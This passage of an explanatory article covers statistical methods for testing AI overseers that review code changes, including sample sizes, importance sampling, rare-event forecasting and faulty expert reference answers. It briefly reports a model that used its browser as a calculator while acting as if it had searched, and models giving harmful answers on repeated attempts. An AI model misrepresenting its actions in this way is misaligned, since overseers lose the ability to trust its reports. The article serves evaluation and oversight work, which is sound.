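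Many good overseers would also fail a test that requires a perfect score. An overseer that misses 1 fault in 20,000 is twice as good as the standard requires, but it has a 78% chance of missing at least one of the 30,000 faults. It would need a miss rate of about 1 in 285,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. The company can make the test fairer by using more faults and allowing a few misses. If it allows one miss, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the test needs about 47,000 faults.

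*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight widely used sets of AI safety tests, which contain between 250 and 2,100 cases each. The table shows what a clean result means for test sets of several sizes, including two larger than any of the eight.

| Cases, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
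|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% | 98% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | under 0.1% | 5% |

Kaur argues against dismissing such tests. Finding no failures in 299 cases rules out a failure rate of 1%, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 cases, more than any of the sets contains.

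A test in which the overseer catches every fault can be strong evidence about a common failure but almost no evidence about a rare one. Suppose the company wants to know whether its overseer misses 1% of faults or 0.5%. Catching all 520 faults in a test is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which should change most people's minds. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and a single miss would be stronger evidence than no misses.

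Comparing two overseers takes even more cases than setting a limit on one. If one overseer fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company may therefore be able to show that both candidates are acceptable but not which is better.

Kaur gives three conditions for drawing conclusions from a test. The sample has to be large enough, the test cases have to represent real use, and success on them has to carry over to cases that pose the same problem in a different form. The rule of three covers only the first. An overseer could catch all 30,000 faults in a test built from older programming languages and still miss every fault in a new one.

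Two of the best-known test sets differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The designers wanted the prompts to resemble attacks, so this difference doesn't make the tests bad, but a clean result on them doesn't put an upper limit on how often a model fails in everyday use.

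### Why testing alone cannot show extremely low rates

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before it came up in AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

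They also examined ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but for one program they calculated that finding the last bug that needed fixing would take 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a vote among the outputs. As with overseers, this works much less well if the versions share a weakness. If two of them failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

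Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a period without failures should give. For someone who begins with no idea of the failure rate, they derived a simple formula. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of lasting a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. If the company's overseer has gone 20 weeks without missing a disastrous fault, it has an even chance of going another 20 weeks and about a 1 in 27 chance of going another ten years.

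Concluding more than this requires a strong prior belief that the system is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence. A good record with similar products provides only limited evidence. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. Mathematical proofs also help, but they apply to a description of the system, which may omit something important about the real one.

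Some later writers took the argument to mean that no test could support a claim stricter than about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never set such a limit. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. They added that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, and that the doubt was now whether people could trust the test equipment and the procedure for deciding which outputs were correct.

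A company testing an AI overseer is in much the same position. It can collect a million verdicts but can't easily find a million faults whose seriousness it is sure of. To test for a modest standard, such as a 1% miss rate, it needs only a few hundred of these faults, so testing works well. The 1993 arguments matter for uses where a single miss would be disastrous. For those uses, the company has to rely partly on other protections, such as limits on what the coding model can do.

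### Tests that repeat one another

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Test cases often break this assumption. Suppose the company plants 10,000 faults in 500 code bases, 20 in each. If the overseer misunderstands how one code base handles errors, it may miss several of the 20 faults there. Testing the overseer on 20 faults in one code base therefore reveals less than testing it on one fault in each of 20 code bases.

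Statisticians measure this with the within-group correlation ρ, which is 0 if results in the same group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m cases per group, the usual correction is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the company's effective sample is 10,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 2,080. After a clean result, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.14%.

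For rare events this formula is only an approximation, as Kaur also warns, because it describes how much an average varies between samples, which is not quite the same as the chance of seeing no failures. That chance depends on how the misses cluster. If the miss rate varies smoothly between code bases (following a beta distribution), the clean result is equivalent to about 3,800 independent trials. If most code bases cause no misses and a few cause the overseer to miss a fifth of the faults, it is equivalent to about 2,470. All of these figures are far below 10,000, so the company would learn more from testing 20 faults in each of 1,000 code bases than from testing 40 in each of 500.

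Repeated attempts by one person raise a similar problem because they are not independent. If an expert tries to fool an overseer 100 times and learns from each attempt, the result is closer to one trial than to 100. Kaur recommends getting a second independent trial by starting again with a different person who knows nothing about the earlier attempts.

Most of an AI model's failures can come from a narrow set of inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. For three combinations of model and problem, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. One model repeatedly went wrong when a problem asked for two sevenths of some golf balls, though it could handle other fractions. Taking a majority vote over several answers to each question removed random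 slips and left the failures even more concentrated.

### Testing the hard cases more often

When failures are concentrated in difficult cases, testers can save a lot of effort by testing those cases more often than they occur in real use and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one serious fault in ten involves concurrency, where two parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. The company suspects its overseer is weak there, so it tests the overseer on 500 concurrency faults and 500 others. The overseer misses 50 concurrency faults and one of the others.

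The raw miss rate is 51 in 1,000, or 5.1%. This is much too high as an estimate for real use, because the test contains five times too many concurrency faults. The company corrects it by weighting each group by its real share:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 1.18%

Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. It weights each failure by the case's frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test. Each missed concurrency fault counts as 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 misses, and each other missed fault counts as 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 misses.

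The correction works only if the company knows the real share of each kind of fault. If concurrency faults make up 20% of serious faults instead of 10%, the estimate rises to 2.16%. Every kind of fault that occurs in use must also have some chance of entering the test. If the company leaves out faults in configuration files, for example, weighting cannot account for them.

Kim and colleagues used a program to find the hard cases. It starts with random questions, records which values appear in the ones the model fails, and chooses those values more often in the next round. It also includes some ordinary questions so that no single failure receives an enormous weight. For one model and problem, this method needed 156 times fewer runs of the model than random testing to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. It also showed that, of two models with accuracy above 99.9% on the same problem,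 one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

The software company would find this method harder to use. The program can learn only from failures it encounters, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to study. They also knew how likely every version of a question was because they had written the template, but nobody has a template that generates real code changes with known probabilities.

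Importance sampling can also deal with randomness in the overseer. An AI reviewer that rejects a faulty change almost every time may still approve it once in 10,000 attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied this kind of randomness in models that are supposed to refuse harmful requests. One model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 attempts at each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

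Researchers have estimated failure rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, without needing 10,000 attempts. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the altered one. The method requires enough access to the model to calculate those probabilities, which a company that rents its AI reviewer may not have. The researchers also found that small changes in wording could shift the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one version of a faulty change may be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different version.

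Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rates of rare behaviours in steps, using only the model's answers. A tester might begin with random inputs, keep the tenth that produce the worst behaviour, and generate similar inputs that produce behaviour at least as bad. The worst tenth of those are one-in-a-hundred cases, and another round reaches one in a thousand. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models give extremely long answers.

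This requires a score that rises gradually as behaviour gets worse. The length of an answer is such a score, and how suspicious an overseer says it is of a change might be another, but an "approve" or "reject" verdict alone would not be enough. The researchers also generated their inputs artificially, and warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Estimates of the probability of very rare events are hard to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It reports that assuming certain measurements of a model's internal activity are independent mainly leads to overestimates for rare events. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could lead a company to reject an overseer that is good enough.

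### A separate threshold for each kind of fault

Even a correct overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one class of fault. In the concurrency example, the overall rate is 1.18%, but the rate for concurrency faults is 10%. This is another reason to set separate thresholds for different classes of fault, as the company might already do when the costs of those faults differ widely.

In Zhao's example of a criterion that counts only severe failures, a company accepts a customer-support model only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of severe failures, such as materially wrong billing advice, is below 2.5% of conversations. The threshold is invented, but the form is useful because awkward phrasing doesn't count against the model and polite answers don't offset bad advice. A sample of 119 independent conversations with no severe failures would meet the criterion.

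Separate thresholds require more testing. Suppose the company sorts serious faults into five classes and wants a miss rate below 1% in each. To be 95% confident about a single class, it must test the overseer on 299 faults with no misses, or 1,495 faults across all five. But each class gives a bad overseer another chance to pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all five classes together, the company can require 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 faults per class, or 2,295 in total, again with no misses. With 50 classes, the same approach takes about 34,000.

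The company therefore has a reason to use few classes and to reserve the strictest thresholds for faults that would do exceptional damage. It also has to define the classes so that different engineers would classify the same fault the same way. If they can't agree whether a fault is a security problem or an ordinary bug, an overseer could pass or fail depending on who classified the faults.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

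A test that produces no failures can still show how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses to predict what will happen on a much larger scale. They estimate each query's chance of producing the bad behaviour, even if the first answer was harmless. They then fit a line to the ten highest chances and extend it.

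The line relates −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of n, where p is the chance exceeded by only one query in n. A straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

The company could do the same with its overseer. Suppose it runs the overseer many times on each of 1,000 faulty changes and records how often the overseer approves each one. In this invented example, −ln p halves at each step.

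| Changes at least this easy to miss | −ln p | Chance that the overseer approves the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | Forecast |

The overseer might well catch every fault in the test, since even the faulty change it is most likely to approve has only a 1.8% chance of approval. But according to the forecast, 100,000 faulty changes will probably include one that the overseer approves more than a third of the time.

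Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous information. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest chance of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

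A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to test next, but it is a weak basis for accepting an overseer when the threshold is 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries, and that the trend among the ten worst test queries continues. A new kind of fault would break both assumptions. An overseer that has never learned to recognise the fault may approve it every time, and the earlier results would not have shown this.

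### Who chooses the hard cases

All these methods depend on the choice of test cases, and people disagree about who should choose them. The team that built the overseer will tend to pick faults it already knows about, which are also the ones it has trained the overseer to catch. A red team may pick contrived faults that no coding model would produce. Faults from past incidents are real, but they come from an older model, and its successor may fail differently.

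OpenAI has compared two ways of predicting how a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. They also used the company's usual hard test, which consists of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. After release, they checked both sets of predictions. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that the hard test covered and whose frequency changed by at least half, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, while the hard test did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

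This is good evidence that a random sample better predicts how often ordinary failures occur. The predictions can still be badly wrong. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one. For the coding overseer, this suggests that it matters whether test changes come with the same files, tools and history as real ones.

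Random samples also tend to miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, then reweighting the results to correct for this. They add that even this would not be enough if a new model had abilities it had no reason to use in the old conversations.

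People who favour hard cases want to know what the overseer does when a disastrous change arrives, not how often that happens. This is reasonable, but the company still has to decide how much a failure on a contrived case should count. Suppose the overseer misses half the faults of some unusual kind. If that kind makes up one in 1,000 serious faults, the misses add 0.05 percentage points to the overseer's miss rate, which hardly matters. If it makes up one in 20, they add 2.5 points, which could decide whether the overseer passes. The company can only guess the share for a kind of fault that nobody has yet seen in use.

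The company can check its choice of cases later by looking up whether each missed fault that comes to light is of a kind the test included. If 40 missed faults surface in a year and 12 are of kinds the test didn't include, the test was leaving out much of what goes wrong. If all 40 are of kinds it did include, then by the rule of three, probably at most about 7% of the missed faults that surface are of other kinds. That would be reassuring about ordinary faults, but a disastrous kind could easily be too rare to appear among 40.

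## What to do when the expert reference answers are wrong or disputed

However the company picks its test cases, somebody has to decide which changes are faulty. If senior engineers decide, the test measures how often the overseer agrees with them. As long as the overseer makes far more mistakes than the engineers, nearly every disagreement is the overseer's mistake, so agreement is a good measure of accuracy. Once the overseer is about as good as the engineers, either side may be wrong when they disagree, and the overseer's score may rise only because it has learned to make the same mistakes as the engineers.

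### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges will agree often if one verdict is very common. An overseer that approves everything agrees with the engineers about 99% of changes. A statistic called Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept its usual approval rate but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

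The overseer in the coding example approves 98.11% of changes, and the engineers consider 99% of them sound. By chance, both would approve 0.9811 × 0.99, or 97.13%, and both would reject 0.0189 × 0.01, or 0.02%, which makes 97.15% in total. They actually agree on 98.91%, so

κ = (0.9891 − 0.9715) / (1 − 0.9715) ≈ 0.62

The overseer that approves everything has a kappa of zero, which is a fairer summary than 99%.

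However, kappa depends on the proportion of faulty changes in the test. With the same miss rate and false alarm rate, the overseer would score 0.89 on a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound changes. A criterion such as "kappa above 0.8" therefore means little unless it also specifies that proportion. Kappa also doesn't reflect the difference in harm between missed faults and false alarms. The lenient overseer described earlier has a kappa of 0.70 and would look like the better choice, even though it misses 40 serious faults a week instead of ten.

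### How faulty references distort the score

Suppose the engineers' reference answers are wrong 5% of the time. A perfect overseer disagrees with them in exactly those cases, so it scores 95%. For yes-or-no verdicts, an imperfect overseer agrees with the reference when both are right or both are wrong. If it is right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the engineers', its score is

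0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932, or 93.2%

A company that required 95% agreement would reject this overseer, although it makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the engineers.

If the company knows the reference error rate, it can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (score − reference error) / (1 − 2 × reference error)

With a score of 93.2% and a reference error rate of 5%, this gives 98% again. But if the company assumes a reference error rate of 4%, the estimate is 97.0%, and if it assumes 6%, the estimate is 99.1%. Changing the engineers' assumed error rate by two percentage points therefore changes the overseer's estimated error rate by more than a factor of three, from 3.0% to 0.9%.

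Reference errors do even more damage when faults are rare. Suppose the engineers wrongly mark 1% of the week's 9,900 sound changes as faulty, and 5% of the 100 faulty ones as sound. Their list of faulty changes then contains 95 faulty changes and 99 sound ones. A perfect overseer would approve the 99 sound changes, so its measured miss rate would be 51% (99 out of 194). The company should therefore have its engineers recheck every change on the list before measuring a miss rate.

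So far we have assumed that the overseer's mistakes are independent of the engineers' mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, the overseer's score will be higher than it should be. In the table, we again assume that 5% of the reference answers are wrong.

| Overseer | True accuracy | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 95% |
| Makes 2% mistakes, independent of the engineers' | 98% | 93.2% |
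| Makes 2% mistakes, all of which the engineers share | 98% | 97% |
| Makes all of the engineers' mistakes and no others | 95% | 100% |
| Makes all of the engineers' mistakes and as many of its own | 90% | 95% |

When the reference answers contain errors, an overseer that is wrong one time in ten can score as well as one that is never wrong. This can happen when the overseer has learned to predict the engineers' judgements, including their mistakes. A very high score can therefore be a bad sign. If the references are wrong in 5% of cases and the overseer agrees with them in 98%, it must be repeating the engineers' mistakes in at least 3% of cases.

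### How often expert answers are wrong

For difficult questions, having only 5% of reference answers wrong would be a good result. The most closely examined example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 questions that experts in many subjects wrote to challenge AI models. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the test's chemistry and biology answers with the published literature. It found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The test's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

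Phan and colleagues ran their own audits of 300 questions each. Experts disputed 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure would be 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to make an answer disputed, so part of the gap between the audits may come from the counting rule.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions with experts and several AI models. They confirmed 668 as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed only the explanation or the notation, so not all 1,143 answers had been wrong. On the questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%.

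In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, physicists at Yale and elsewhere, found similar problems in six physics benchmarks. They sorted 308 answers marked wrong by cause. The question or its reference answer was at fault in 194 cases, the grading program had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a mistake in 19. For two of the benchmarks, the physicists checked questions whether or not the model's answer had been marked wrong, and found flaws in 30 of 50 questions in one and 21 of 56 in the other. Many of these flaws were missing assumptions that left the question without a unique answer.

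Tests that run code can also be faulty references. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

These rates are probably much higher than the error rate for everyday questions because of how people build hard tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter leaves 190 good questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, since a model seldom gives the same wrong answer as the expert. The share of wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%. The software company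 would get the same effect if it built a hard test from changes on which earlier AI reviewers had disagreed with its engineers.

### Auditing only the disagreements

When an overseer disagrees with the reference answers, an expert can recheck the disputed questions. This takes little time because disagreements are few. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that the model had failed at every attempt. That is enough to show that a model is better than its score, but it cannot reveal questions on which the model and the reference agree on a wrong answer.

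Suppose the company tests its overseer on 1,000 changes, and the references are wrong about 50 of them. The overseer makes the same mistake on 30 of those and is right about everything else. It disagrees with the references on 20 changes, so it scores 98%. An auditor looks at the 20, finds that the overseer was right every time, and corrects the references. The overseer now scores 100%, but its true accuracy is still 97%.

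To find the other 30 errors, the company has to audit some of the agreements too. A random 200 of the 980 agreements would contain about six of these errors, enough to show that the corrected score is too high, provided the auditor can recognise the mistakes. The auditor should also work without seeing either verdict, because an expert who knows that the overseer and a colleague both approved a change has a strong reason to stop looking.

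### Testing whether a model can replace a human judge

A company that already relies on human reviewers may want to know whether a model would be as good as one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a statistical test for this question. It assumes that nobody has the true answers and uses the judgements of several people instead. It works as follows:

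1. At least three people and the model judge the same items. Fifty to 100 items are often enough.
2. The tester leaves out one person, say Ana, and measures how well the model and Ana each match the remaining people on every item.
3. The tester calculates the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as Ana does, and the share on which Ana matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both shares.
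4. The model beats Ana if its share is significantly larger than hers minus a margin, ε (epsilon).
5. The tester repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of comparisons. The winning rate is the share of people the model beats, and the model passes if this is at least one half.

A slightly worse model may still be worth using because it is cheaper than a person, and the margin ε accounts for this. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost the most.

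Suppose Ana and the model do equally well on 80 of 100 changes, the model does better on 8, and Ana does better on 12. The model's share is 88% and Ana's is 92%. With the margin of 0.2 used for experts, the model has to exceed 72%, which it easily does. With the margin of 0.1 used for crowd workers, it has to exceed 82%, and 100 changes are too few to be confident that it does. The same verdicts would therefore let the model replace an expert but not a crowd worker. A larger margin for experts makes sense for a researcher with a limited budget, but it seems backwards for overseeing risky changes, since those are the changes the company hired experts for.

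On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the study's six models passed under some prompting method. Results also varied within a task. When judging photographs of skin lesions, models passed on colour features but struggled with shape features such as asymmetry. A company should therefore test a code reviewer separately on, for example, security and readability.

Those models date from 2024, but newer ones do not pass everywhere either. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes all three designers of the original test, evaluated 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

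The new version also works when each person has judged only a few items. The original compares the model with each person separately, so each person has to judge many items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people judged only ten pairs each, and the winning rate was uninformative. Omar and colleagues instead draw three human judgements for each item, replace one with the model's, and calculate how much agreement within the panel changes. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items and measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two judges. By default, the model passes if they can be confident that it raises disagreement by less than a tenth. For example, if human agreement is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30, so agreement must stay above 0.67 when the model replaces a person.

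One dataset of small photographs also had its original labels, which made it possible to check whether the test picked accurate models. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is encouraging, but people labelled about 94% of those photographs correctly, and a test that relies on human judgement should work best where people are rarely wrong.

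The original test has a serious weakness when faults are rare. A random sample of 100 of the company's changes would contain about one serious fault, so an overseer that approved everything would tie with the engineers on the other 99 and pass the test against every engineer. The company could avoid this by including many more faulty changes or by using a chance-corrected measure, as the newer version of the test does.

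Neither version can show that a model detects more than people do. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model gets the best possible result in their comparison by always giving the majority's answer. If three engineers overlook a fault and the overseer finds it, the overseer scores worse than they do on that change. Both versions also test the model as a substitute for one person on a panel, where the others can outvote it, and a company loses that protection if it replaces the whole panel.

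### Answers that do not rest on one expert's opinion

The company can get reference answers in other ways, and each exposes different mistakes.

| Source of the answer | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faults planted on purpose | Missed faults of any kind that somebody can build | Missed faults of kinds nobody thought of |
| Computer-checked proofs and programs | Any breach of the written specification | Errors in the specification |
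| Later outcomes | Mistakes that the overseer and all the experts shared | Faults that cause no visible trouble, and false alarms |
| Panels of experts | Slips, ambiguities and missing conditions | Beliefs that the whole panel shares |

To plant a fault, an engineer takes a change that seems sound and alters it so that it does something wrong. The engineer then runs the altered version to confirm the fault, because some alterations turn out to be harmless and a perfect overseer would approve those. Next, the overseer judges both versions. If it rejects only the altered version, it has probably noticed the fault. If it rejects both, it may just be strict, or the original may have had its own fault.

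Unlike expert labels, planted faults provide a known answer even if nobody can spot the fault. A database specialist could plant 200 subtle faults, and the company could show them to its ordinary engineers and keep the ones they miss. An overseer that only imitates those engineers would miss these faults too, while one that looks for faults itself should catch some of them.

Planting faults also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If an overseer catches 45 of 50 planted faults (90%) and 18 real ones, there were probably about 20 real faults and it missed two. This assumes that real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the overseer catches only 60% of real faults, there were 30 and it missed 12.

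A program verifies every step of a computer-checked proof, so the checking doesn't depend on human judgement. People still have to specify what the proof should establish. Suppose a company asks for proof that a sorting function always returns a list in the right order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that specification, so the company also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. Nobody knows how to write a specification for much of what reviewers care about, such as whether a change will be easy to maintain.

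Backtesting compares judgments with later outcomes, which can show that everyone was wrong, including the experts. But it has outcomes only for approved changes, because rejected changes never ship. To measure false alarms this way, where good changes are rejected, the company would have to run a sample of rejected changes somewhere they can do no harm.

Expert panels are often the only option for questions that no program or outcome can settle. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a procedure for building tests in medicine and law. One expert writes the question and answer, a second answers the question without seeing the first's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. The procedure corrected the original in about 20% of cases, often because the question was ambiguous or left out a condition.

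Adding experts to a panel helps little if they all share a false belief, just as a second AI reviewer helps little if it misses the same faults as the first. Discussion can bring out an argument that only one expert had thought of, but it can also spread a confident expert's mistake, so experts should write down their own answers before they talk.

### Agreement where experts legitimately differ

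Some disagreements remain even when everyone has understood the question and made no mistakes. Two good engineers may disagree about whether a function is too long, as experts do about many fuzzy research judgements. In such cases, a threshold like 95% agreement with an expert requires the overseer to imitate one person's taste.

A threshold can still be meaningful if the company compares it with how often people agree with each other. Suppose 70% of engineers would approve each disputed change and 30% would reject it. Two random engineers would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while an overseer that always sides with the majority would agree with a random engineer 70% of the time. The overseer exceeds the human agreement rate because it is more predictable, without being more correct than anyone.

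Whether that is good depends on who is in the minority. If most of the 30% are security specialists, an overseer that follows the majority will ignore the people whose objections matter most. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed the test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. They suggest running the test within each group if the model should represent all of them. If nobody recorded who belonged to which group, they offer a stricter version that also fails a model if it makes the panel much more consistent than people are, because that hides real differences of opinion.

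At the other extreme, when people hardly agree, passing the test means very little. In the same simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once chance-corrected human agreement fell below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only when this agreement is at least 0.2.

The company can also settle the question with a rule, such as a 100-line limit on functions. The overseer's agreement with the rule then measures how faithfully it applies company policy, which is useful to know even if some engineers dislike the policy.

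If the dispute is about a fact, such as whether a change can lose data, a ruling does not help. The company can keep the unresolved cases separate, as Zhai and colleagues did with their 689 uncertain questions, and report accuracy as a range. Suppose its engineers settle 900 of 1,000 test changes and the overseer is right about 873 of them, or 97%. Its accuracy on the whole test is then between 87.3% and 97.3%, depending on how many of the other 100 it got right. If the company needs 95%, it has to resolve more of the disputed cases or stop using the overseer for changes of that kind.

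## Whether to compare with a baseline or with a fixed standard

A requirement of 95% accuracy is a fixed standard. The company could instead test whether an overseer is better than the alternative, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose its current AI reviewer misses 30 of the week's 100 serious faults and a new one misses 10. The new reviewer is better, but if each missed fault costs $10,000, it still lets through $100,000 of damage a week, ten times what the company can accept.

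The main argument for comparing with a baseline is that the company will use some oversight method next week whatever it decides. Suppose its current AI reviewer misses 30 of the week's 100 serious faults and a new one misses 10. If the company rejects the new reviewer for failing a fixed standard and keeps the old one, 20 more faults get through. A comparison also requires less knowledge, because the company can tell that missing 10 faults is better than missing 30 without estimating how much harm a fault does.

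Comparisons also cope better with faulty reference answers. If a share e of the references is wrong, and neither overseer's mistakes are related to those errors, then

measured difference in accuracy = true difference × (1 − 2e)

If 5% of the references are wrong, a true lead of 2 points appears as 1.8, but the better overseer still tends to score higher. This does not hold if one overseer has learned the references' mistakes.

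The argument for a fixed standard is that the baseline may be terrible. Anthropic compared its command filter with paid testers who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a filter that stopped 20% would also have beaten them. A comparison can also leave out the best option, such as not letting the model touch payment code at all. A standard based on the cost of faults avoids both problems, but the company has to know that cost.

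### Performance gap recovered

The best-known relative score in oversight research is performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it to study whether people could train models that know more than they do. A small AI model took the place of the people. The score needs three measurements:

1. Weak performance: researchers train the small model on correct answers and test it.
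2. Weak-to-strong performance: the small model labels new examples, mistakes included. The researchers train a large model on those labels and test it.
3. Ceiling: they train the large model on correct answers and test it.

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

PGR is 0 if the large model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if it had been trained on correct answers.

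The large model copied some of its teacher's mistakes but nearly always ended up better than its teacher, probably because it already had much of the ability the task required and the labels only had to bring that out. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost zero with the weakest teachers to above 40% with stronger ones. It was only about 10% for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which was discouraging because developers use such predictions as a training reward.

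These models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the score. Very different overseers can have the same PGR, which is a weakness when it is used as a standard.

| Weak performance | Ceiling | PGR | Resulting accuracy | Errors in 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.9 | 87% | 130 |
| 95% | 99% | 0.9 | 98.6% | 14 |

A model with a perfect PGR may still perform poorly if the ceiling is low. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one large model solved only 7.4% of grade-school mathematics problems after training on correct answers, so a PGR of 1 would still have meant failing more than nine problems in ten.

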